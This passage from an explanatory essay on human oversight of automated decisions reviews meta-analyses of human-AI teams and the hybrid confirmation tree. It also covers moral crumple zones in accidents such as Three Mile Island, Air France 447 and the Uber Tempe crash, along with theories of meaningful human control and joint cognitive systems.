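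Berger and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. The factor for feedback in general was only 2.4, which is weak evidence of an association, but in experiments with explanations it was 21, which is strong evidence. In experiments without explanations, they found no sign that feedback mattered.

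This could be why explanations seem useless on average. A participant who reads a plausible reason but never finds out whether the answer was right can't learn which reasons to trust. With feedback, the same participant might notice that the AI's reasons are poor in certain kinds of cases.

The evidence for this is limited. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. On the other hand, most studies reported only average performance over the whole session, which could hide improvement towards the end.

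Feedback can also be hard to provide outside a laboratory. If the benefits office wrongly refuses a claimant who never appeals, the caseworker is unlikely to learn of the mistake. The hiring and lending professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained of the same problem.

### Combining judgments without giving advice

People and AI together can do better than either alone only if each is right in some cases where the other is wrong. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace such differences to two sources. People and AI may have different information, or they may process the same information differently. In one of their experiments, participants estimated house prices with help from a model that used only tabular data, and a photograph of the house provided some information the model lacked. In another, people and AI classified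 the same images but had different strengths. Both sources helped teams outperform either partner.

The differences also limit how much combining the two can help. If the benefits software is wrong on 5% of claims, and caseworkers working alone would get half of those right, even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers could be right on at most 97.5% of claims.

A caseworker who sees the software's answer may fail to use these differences, by following bad advice or rejecting good advice. An alternative is to collect the two judgments separately and combine them by a fixed rule. Berger and colleagues tested a rule called the **hybrid confirmation tree**:

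1. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer decides it.

The ten datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than people given AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (credible interval 3.73 to 5.27). People who were weak at the task gained most from the tree.

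The advantage comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree. People who received AI advice switched to a correct AI answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person, with no earlier answer to defend, agreed with the correct AI answer 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who had received advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The tree does better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

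The tree makes fewer errors in total than people with AI advice, but it lets more of the AI's errors through. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than they were. An office that mainly fears wrongful refusals by the software might prefer people with AI advice, even though they make more errors overall.

The 47% also shows that errors are not independent, because a case that misleads the AI often misleads people too. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) likewise finds that combining judgments appears to work only when human and AI errors are uncorrelated. The difference is large in the benefits office, where caseworkers are right 90% of the time and the software 95%:

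| Arrangement | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 90% |
| Caseworker who sees the software's answer | about 92% |
| Confirmation tree, with second caseworkers as accurate as those in the ten datasets | about 94% |
| Software alone | 95% |
| Confirmation tree, if all errors were independent | about 98% |

If errors were independent, the tree would cut the software's errors by more than half. At the rates in the datasets, the tree does better than advice but slightly worse than the software alone. Those rates come from other tasks, where the AI was much less accurate, so the office would have to measure its own.

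The tree also needs more staff. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest that organisations could save their best experts for these cases. The tree fails when people are poor at the task. In one dataset, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews only 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI, and some forms of AI advice with explanations did better than the tree.

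Berger and colleagues paired judgments that people had already made alone, and did not run the tree as a working procedure. In practice, a second caseworker who knows a file has arrived because of a disagreement may judge it differently.

A fixed rule for dividing cases between people and AI can make the two together more accurate than either alone, even when the AI is better on average. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the factual accuracy of text only where the AI's confidence was at or below a threshold. The combined ratings were 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the cases where the AI was unsure.

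### The same pattern with language models

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers, and update the results as new papers appear. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

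| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one generation of AI. The synergy figure is less certain than the augmentation figure because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded experiments with outlying results, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained significant.

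In the new data, experiments that divided the work between people and AI did better on both augmentation and synergy. Experiments in which the AI explained its output also had higher augmentation, which was not the case in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test, because they made many comparisons and the experiments differed in several ways at once. The finding on divided work still supports the system-level conception more than the three experiments in the earlier analysis could.

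The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They also had a model from a different developer audit the agents. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from titles and abstracts and 83% of those made from full texts, and it found no wrong figures among the effect sizes it checked from 30 papers.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Access to the model hardly helped the physicians, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than those without it.

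In other studies, physicians have made more use of AI suggestions. According to *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Some of this improvement may have come from seeing the same cases twice.

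The form of the advice can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians given advice were more accurate overall in radiology than those given none, but neither a model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved accuracy. A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Wang and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

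### What happens as AI improves

AI is now much stronger than it was in experiments published before mid-2023. It presumably now outperforms people on many tasks where people used to be better. In those experiments, when the AI was better alone, adding a person made the results worse on average. If the caseworkers keep responding to advice in the same way, improving the software's accuracy from 95% to 99% makes them slightly more accurate but leaves them further behind the software.

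People's responses to AI may change over time. Berger, Burton and colleagues could track participants from case to case in three of the older studies. Those participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them only if the task gave them informative signals. In the 2024 meta-analysis, average synergy also rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023. That trend could reflect better-designed experiments, but the newer figure of −0.35 for generative AI gives little reason to expect it to continue on its own. Even the newer figure lags behind the technology, because it comes only from peer-reviewed papers, which often test outdated models.

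Following the AI more often would narrow the gap, but a caseworker who always follows it only matches it. To do better, the caseworker has to have information the AI lacks, for example, that a fire made the claimant miss a deadline. An experiment that gives the person and the AI the same file can't measure the value of that information.

An anonymous referee of an early version of the 2024 paper raised the strongest objection to judging reviewers by these averages. The referee argues in *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information* that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the published paper that people may be worth including if they reduce such errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average.

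Review can be worthwhile in the benefits office too, even if it adds more errors than it removes, because a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrong payment. But the pooled experiments do not show whether reviewers catch rare, serious errors, and Bainbridge's argument about vigilance suggests that such errors are among the hardest to catch.

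## How operators come to carry the blame

When a serious error gets past a reviewer, the reviewer's name is on the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the reviewer often becomes a **moral crumple zone**, a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person. The public goes on believing that the machine is sound, and the people who designed, bought and managed it attract less attention.

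Nobody has to plan this. Elish distinguishes it from ordinary scapegoating because it follows from the way organisations arrange automated work.

### How control and blame come apart

The process has roughly four steps:

1. Control spreads. Designers decide what the screen shows, managers decide how many people watch it, and software does most of the work.
2. Formal authority stays with one person, such as the pilot in command.
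3. When something goes wrong, the problem reaches that person last, often with little time left.
4. Investigators and journalists ask who could have stopped it, and settle on the same person.

In aviation, the rules produce the second and third steps. An American regulation has for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although the autopilot now does most of the flying. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, the autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed.

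Psychological tendencies may encourage the fourth step. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites research in which people credited a larger group for good outcomes than they blamed for bad ones. People also overestimate how predictable events were once they know the outcome. There is also a legal reason. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

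Suppose the fictional benefits office wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant is evicted. The supplier designed a screen that hides the payslips, and a manager allowed twenty seconds per claim, but a caseworker approved the refusal. If the office hired that caseworker mainly to avoid the rules on full automation, it can also blame them for the mistake.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The backup supply couldn't replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

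According to Elish, nothing in the control room showed the operators that the valves were closed. They also had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but it also stated that only human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident. Elish observes that "human error" in such accounts generally means the operator's error, not the designer's. The managers had kept the reactor running although the pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and they had told workers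 to test valves in a way that cut corners.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they took far more of the blame than their share of control justified. The case also shows that the power to override a machine, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, can do harm when the operator has the wrong information.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped preventing dangerous manoeuvres. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and for over a minute the plane was high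 enough to do this easily.

The cockpit's design made this harder. The two control sticks moved independently, so neither pilot could feel that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed.

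French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the cockpit's feedback and the crew's responses and training. American news outlets opened their coverage with the pilots' role. Elish notes that a CNN report waited until its second half to mention that Airbus had begun replacing the tubes on this model because of icing, but had not yet replaced them on this plane.

French courts took 17 years to convict anyone. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019 and a trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. On 21 May 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Its summary of their faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), includes these findings:

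- Airbus underrated the seriousness of the sensor failure and was slow to inform airlines about it.
- Airbus did not provide a cockpit message explaining the cause of the fault, which would have helped the crew respond.
- Air France had not trained its pilots adequately for the situation.
- Air France had made too little use of reports from crews who met the same problem in 2008 and 2009.

The court rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). That phrase seems to leave the pilots with no responsibility, but in its summary the court said more cautiously that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly. Both companies said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and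 the prosecutors' submissions.

The ruling supports much of Elish's analysis but also shows that blame can shift. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a widely reported accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians gave another. By the time the press reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A *New York Times* headline attributed the accidents to a "Computer Mistake".

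Elish chose these few famous cases to explain a concept, so they can't show how often operators take more than their share of blame.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was sitting behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

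| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg, but never classified her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determined that a collision was imminent and left the emergency to the driver |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez began to steer away |

Uber had programmed the car to make an emergency stop only if this would prevent a collision, not if it would merely make one less severe. It had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

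About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible, as Elish recounts. The NTSB does not assign blame, but it found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Its chairman, however, described the behavior of both the driver and the software as "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car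 Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that, with no second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

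### Whom people blame in experiments

To test how people assign blame, researchers have described crashes to them and varied who was driving. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars with a main driver and a standby driver, each of which could be a person or a machine. In every story, the car killed a pedestrian.

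When the standby driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed that driver about as much whether it was a person or a machine. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, participants blamed the person more than the machine, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies.

In the first study, having a person on standby reduced the blame a machine received. Participants gave a machine acting as main driver 68 points of blame when its standby was also a machine and 57 when its standby was a person, although the machine had made the same mistake. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Elish's idea. But the size of the effect varied a lot across the five studies. In the largest, with 2,000 participants, people received less than 3 points more blame than machines.

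In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked whether people make allowances for a driver who can't react in time. Each of 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed. The driver had been paying attention in some versions, reading the news or choosing a podcast in others, and letting their mind wander in others.

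Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more than attentive drivers. They assigned about the same blame to drivers whose minds had wandered as to drivers who had chosen to do something else. They also did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer, both of which received far less than the driver.

People may even blame passengers. In an early version of Awad and colleagues' paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants assigned some blame to people in fully automated cars. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a similar finding, partly explained by the belief that passengers should have foreseen possible harm.

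Other results are evidence against the concept. Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes a study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. The cars were again partly automated, and the driver had to be ready to take control. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, covering driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether that was a person or a machine.

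Meier and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with Elish's account than Liu's are, because the people and machines in their stories acted independently, and a moral crumple zone needs a person whose job is to supervise the machine. Liu's study did involve such a person, so it suggests that the public doesn't always side with the technology. All these participants judged short invented stories, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence might judge differently.

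### When nobody is to blame, or only the machine

The moral crumple zone, in which someone receives more blame than they deserve, is easy to confuse with the **responsibility gap**, in which nobody deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the latter term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) for harm caused by machines that learn. He argued that if neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted what such a machine would do, it is unfair to hold either responsible. The same accident can involve both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone, because people who want a culprit may blame the nearest operator even when nobody deserves it.

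Some philosophers doubt that such gaps exist. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people's existing ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. The gap in the benefits office may be smaller than it first appears, because a manager could have predicted that the software would misread some payslips, even if nobody could have predicted which ones.

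An operator can also shift blame onto the machine. A caseworker might tell a refused claimant that "the computer decided", even though the caseworker had the file and the power to change the outcome. The excuse may work. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people escaped blame more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) raises a similar worry about workplaces, where employees may be harder to hold accountable if a robot can take the blame.

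Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the office promised never to discipline caseworkers for following the software, it would protect them from unfair blame but also give careless ones an excuse. Making caseworkers answer for every error would remove that excuse, but they would then take the blame for errors they couldn't have seen.

### When it is fair to blame the operator

An obvious objection to Elish is that some operators really are negligent. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Records showed a television programme streaming to her phone throughout, although her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. Uber had trained her to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks and had banned phone use. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the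 crash or reduce its force.

But Uber could have foreseen this. The NTSB describes human beings as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber's occasional checks of the recordings had caught 18 safety drivers breaking its rule on phone use. It fired nine, retrained the other nine, and kept sending safety drivers out alone.

Both the driver and the company can therefore deserve blame. Blaming one does not lessen the blame the other deserves, so holding Vasquez responsible did not require prosecutors to spare Uber. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) similarly argues that soldiers who work with AI may be partly blameworthy for harm to civilians, even though they could not have caused it without the technology around them.

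Four conditions help to separate fair blame from misplaced blame. The operator needs **knowledge** of what is going wrong, **time** to respond, **authority** to intervene and the **ability** to do so, which includes training and a realistic demand on attention. The table applies them to the three accidents and to a caseworker who has twenty seconds per claim and sees only a summary:

| | Three Mile Island operators | Air France 447 pilots | Tempe safety driver | Hurried caseworker |
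|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Misleading readings | Stall warnings that stopped and restarted | Knew the system's limits, and had a clear view of the road | Can't see the evidence |
| Time | Hours | About four minutes | Two to four seconds if attentive | Twenty seconds |
| Authority | Could override the pumps, though Elish considers their authority insufficient | Full control | Full control | Can refuse to approve |
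| Ability | Badly designed control room | Inadequate training for this failure | Could have put the phone away, but not stayed fully alert on every shift | Can't check what the summary omits |

The caseworker deserves little blame for a wrong decision that looks like all the others, even though they have full authority to reject it. Vasquez deserves more, because she could have put the phone away. The case against her would be much weaker if her mind had wandered after an hour alone in the car. The participants studied by Beckers and colleagues did not make this distinction, which is a reason not to let public opinion decide who is to blame.

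The conditions also apply to managers and designers, who often meet them more easily than operators do. Uber's managers had the authority to put a second person back in each car, and months in which to do it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* also recommends checking whether an organisation expects too much of its operators or gives them conflicting roles. The caseworker's daily target could create such a conflict.

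### Matching responsibility to control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to match responsibility to control before an accident happens. Diplomats and campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets out two conditions for such control that could also apply to other systems, such as self-driving cars. The conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

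The **tracking** condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If a reason to act differently arises, the system should act differently. Uber's car failed this condition because a person crossing the road is a reason to brake, but until Uber changed the software after the crash, the car could not predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk intended to cross. Benefits software fails in the same way if officials would excuse a claimant who missed a deadline because of a fire, but the form has nowhere to record the fire.

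The **tracing** condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do, how it might affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The decision that makes someone responsible for a harm may come long before it. A drunk driver who cannot avoid hitting a pedestrian is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. By the same reasoning, whoever removed the second crew member could share responsibility for Herzberg's death with the safety driver.

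Neither condition requires a person to approve each output, and clicking "approve" is not enough to meet either one. A system could meet both while nobody was watching it, if it responded to the right reasons and someone who understood it could answer for it. On this account, control belongs to the whole arrangement, as in the system-level conception of oversight.

One difficulty with tracking is that people's reasons conflict. Uber's engineers wanted to avoid needless emergency stops, while pedestrians want cars to brake whenever there is doubt. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by how closely they connect to the system's behaviour, from a driver's immediate intentions to a society's general values. This makes conflicts easier to describe, but somebody still has to decide whose reasons should prevail.

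A more worrying weakness of tracing is that it requires only one person, so a company could try to satisfy it by training an operator, explaining the system's limits and having the operator accept responsibility in writing. The operator would understand the system and their own responsibility but might still lack the time or ability to prevent harm, in which case the condition would have produced a moral crumple zone. The tracking condition offers some protection, since a system that ignores pedestrians fails it no matter who has accepted responsibility. A stronger version of tracing would also require that the person could have changed the outcome, at the time or earlier.

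The proposal doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, so two inspectors could disagree about the same car. It also concerns who ought to answer for an outcome, but Beckers and colleagues' experiment suggests that someone else may end up taking the blame.

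## Treating people and machines as one working system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute control to a whole arrangement of people and machines. Decades earlier, researchers who studied nuclear plants and cockpits had begun to attribute thinking to such arrangements. They treat the people and machines as a single unit that does cognitive work, which they call a **joint cognitive system**, and judge it by how well it performs as a whole.

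Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out the idea in 1983 in *Cognitive systems engineering* (republished as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999). They define a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. A person fits this definition, and so can a person working with a machine. They argue that an engineer cannot understand such a pair by studying each part separately. The operator works with a mental model of the machine, and the designer builds assumptions about the operator into the machine. In the fictional benefits office, the designer may have put only a verdict on the screen because they assumed caseworkers would already know the file. If the caseworkers have never seen the file, the arrangement works badly, even if neither the software nor the caseworkers are at fault.

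In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Hollnagel and Woods emphasize what a system does more than what it contains, and above all whether it can stay in control when conditions change. The name of their field, cognitive systems engineering, has caused some confusion. *engineering cognitive systems* (2017) quotes Hollnagel's distinction between doing systems engineering from a cognitive point of view and engineering the joint system itself. He and Woods meant the second. An engineer who assumed the first might give the benefits office a more readable screen and change nothing else there.

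### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

The best-known example of this approach is an airliner coming in to land. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Edwin Hutchins uses it to explain **distributed cognition**, the idea that thinking can be spread across several people and their tools. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, had observed crews on more than 100 flights.

A jet's wing is shaped for high speed. To fly slowly without stalling, the crew extends panels on the wing, called slats and flaps, in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight and so changes from flight to flight. Extending the panels much too early puts a strain on them. The crew therefore needs several exact numbers during one of the busiest parts of the flight. On a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, they manage it like this:

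1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display and turns to the matching card in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots as the minimum speed with the panels retracted and 128 knots as the landing speed with full flaps.
2. That pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud.
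3. Both pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dials to match the card.
4. As the plane slows, the needle approaches each marker in turn. The pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot moves the lever.
5. On the final approach, both pilots compare their markers with the card and with each other's dials.

Once the markers are in place, neither pilot has to remember 227. They only have to see how close the needle is to a marker, and an interruption is much less likely to move a marker than to make a pilot forget the number.

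Pilots also use the dial in a way nobody designed. An orange marker shows the target speed, and its base is about ten knots wide. If the needle points at any part of it, the plane is within five knots of the target, so the pilot doesn't have to subtract. The engineers chose that width to make the marker easy to find without hiding more than one large tick on the scale.

Hutchins concludes that "the memory of the cockpit is not made primarily of pilot memory". This matters in practice whether or not a cockpit has a mind. A test of each pilot's memory would predict little about whether the crew extends the flaps at the right speed. An engineer who replaced the dial with a digital number could remove the ten-knot trick without knowing it existed.

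It is hard to decide where a working system ends. Hollan, Hutchins and David Kirsh draw the boundary of a cognitive process around all the elements that work together to perform a function, wherever they are. That includes the booklet of cards, and arguably the airline's training department and the regulator too. If a crew extends the flaps at the wrong speed, a researcher can always find another contributing factor a little further out, so the theory can explain any accident afterwards without predicting any.

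Researchers can still show that a particular description of a system is wrong. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, studied pilots who flew more than one type of aircraft. Bodily routines the pilots had learned in one cockpit reappeared in another. Roth, Mavin and Munro argue that Hutchins's approach improved on studies of individual pilots but missed this kind of knowledge.

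Looking beyond the individual can also make a claim easier to test. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* recounts how the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later investigated such mismatches and identified systematic causes. The claim that Kinnebrook was careless would have been harder to check. But researchers have to supply the safeguard themselves, and should fix the system's boundary and the measure of success before they know the outcome.

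### From good parts to a good whole

The theory supports the system-level conception through a short argument:

1. People and their tools do cognitive work together.
2. Changing one part therefore changes the tasks of the others.
3. Parts that work well alone may therefore work badly together.
4. An organisation should therefore design and test the whole.

Hutchins's cockpit study is good evidence that people and tools share the work. Larry Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear plant, described in *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), shows how a change meant to improve one part of a system can alter everybody's job. After Three Mile Island, the plant's managers told staff to follow written procedures word for word, but the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. Staff were in the wrong whether they broke a procedure or followed one that turned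 out to be inadequate. They developed an unofficial way of working, which one of them called "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". The managers had wanted to remove human judgment, but staff now also had to judge when to depart from the procedures.

Models of alarms show that good components can form a system that performs poorly. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, a paper from the mid-1980s, summarises work that treats an automatic alarm and the person who responds to it as two decision-makers, one after the other. Together they can do much better or much worse than the alarm alone. An alarm that leans towards one answer quickly loses its value to the person, even if it is very sensitive.

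Suppose the benefits office buys an alarm that flags decisions likely to be wrong, and the caseworkers have 320 hours to check the flagged files. The three settings below are equally sensitive, with a d′ of 2, and differ only in how readily the alarm goes off:

| Setting | Wrong decisions flagged, out of 500 | Right decisions flagged, out of 9,500 | Flags that are justified | Time for each flagged file |
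|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes off easily | 490 | about 4,950 | 9% | 3.5 minutes |
| Medium | 420 | about 1,490 | 22% | 10 minutes |
| Goes off rarely | 250 | about 220 | 54% | 41 minutes |

A supplier who tested the alarm alone might choose the setting that goes off easily, because it misses only ten wrong decisions. But caseworkers would then have three and a half minutes per file, and would soon learn that ten flags out of eleven are false. The medium setting might leave fewer errors. The office can't tell from the table and has to try the settings with caseworkers, because the answer depends on how they respond to false alarms and lack of time.

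The theory does not fully support the last step, from "may work badly" to "should test the whole". If two parts hardly affect each other, an organisation can safely test them separately, as it would a caseworker and a pocket calculator. Testing people and machines together is also expensive, and no test covers every situation. Woods and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their book's opening parable, in which "enlightened people" blame an accident on managers and designers instead of the operator. When the managers ask how anyone knows that the proposed fixes will be worth the fortunes they cost, the enlightened people have no ready answer.

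Practitioners have turned the argument for treating people and machines as one system into a procedure. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, sets out steps that begin with a project's rationale and the skills a new tool will affect, followed by an analysis of the thinking the work requires, and then testing. The federation wants designers and controllers to develop new tools together, with the goals of the whole system in mind. The guidance shows that people who do safety-critical work find the theory useful, but it is not evidence that the procedure prevents accidents.

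### The person as a filter

Woods also applied the theory to decision support, using an imaginary "computer consultant" modelled on the expert systems of the time, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. The user starts a session, the program prompts for data and gives an answer, and the user accepts or overrides it. The designers mainly aim to make a program that is usually right. Without meaning to, they also design a job for the user, who has to do what the program can't, which is to collect its data and filter out its bad answers.

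A benefits caseworker may type in a claimant's income and then approve the system's decision. Woods pointed out that very little was known about how well people could do this kind of job.

He also described a trap he called the responsibility-authority double bind. The user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject what the program offers. Some users find grounds to reject everything, which makes the program useless. Others stop overriding it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. People who refer a problem to a human specialist avoid the trap because they usually hand over authority and responsibility together.

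One remedy is for the user to solve the case alone and then compare answers with the machine. Woods doubted this would work, partly because the double bind remains and partly because the human and the machine duplicate each other's work instead of contributing different things. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, some physicians gave up correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's, which suggests that his doubt was reasonable.

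Woods preferred machines that help a person reach a decision. He drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of people who went to computing advisers for help. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for some facts and handed down a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the one the person had. In the better sessions, the adviser and the person worked out together what the problem was. Benefits software built on this model might flag a payslip that conflicts with the declared income and leave the caseworker to find out why.

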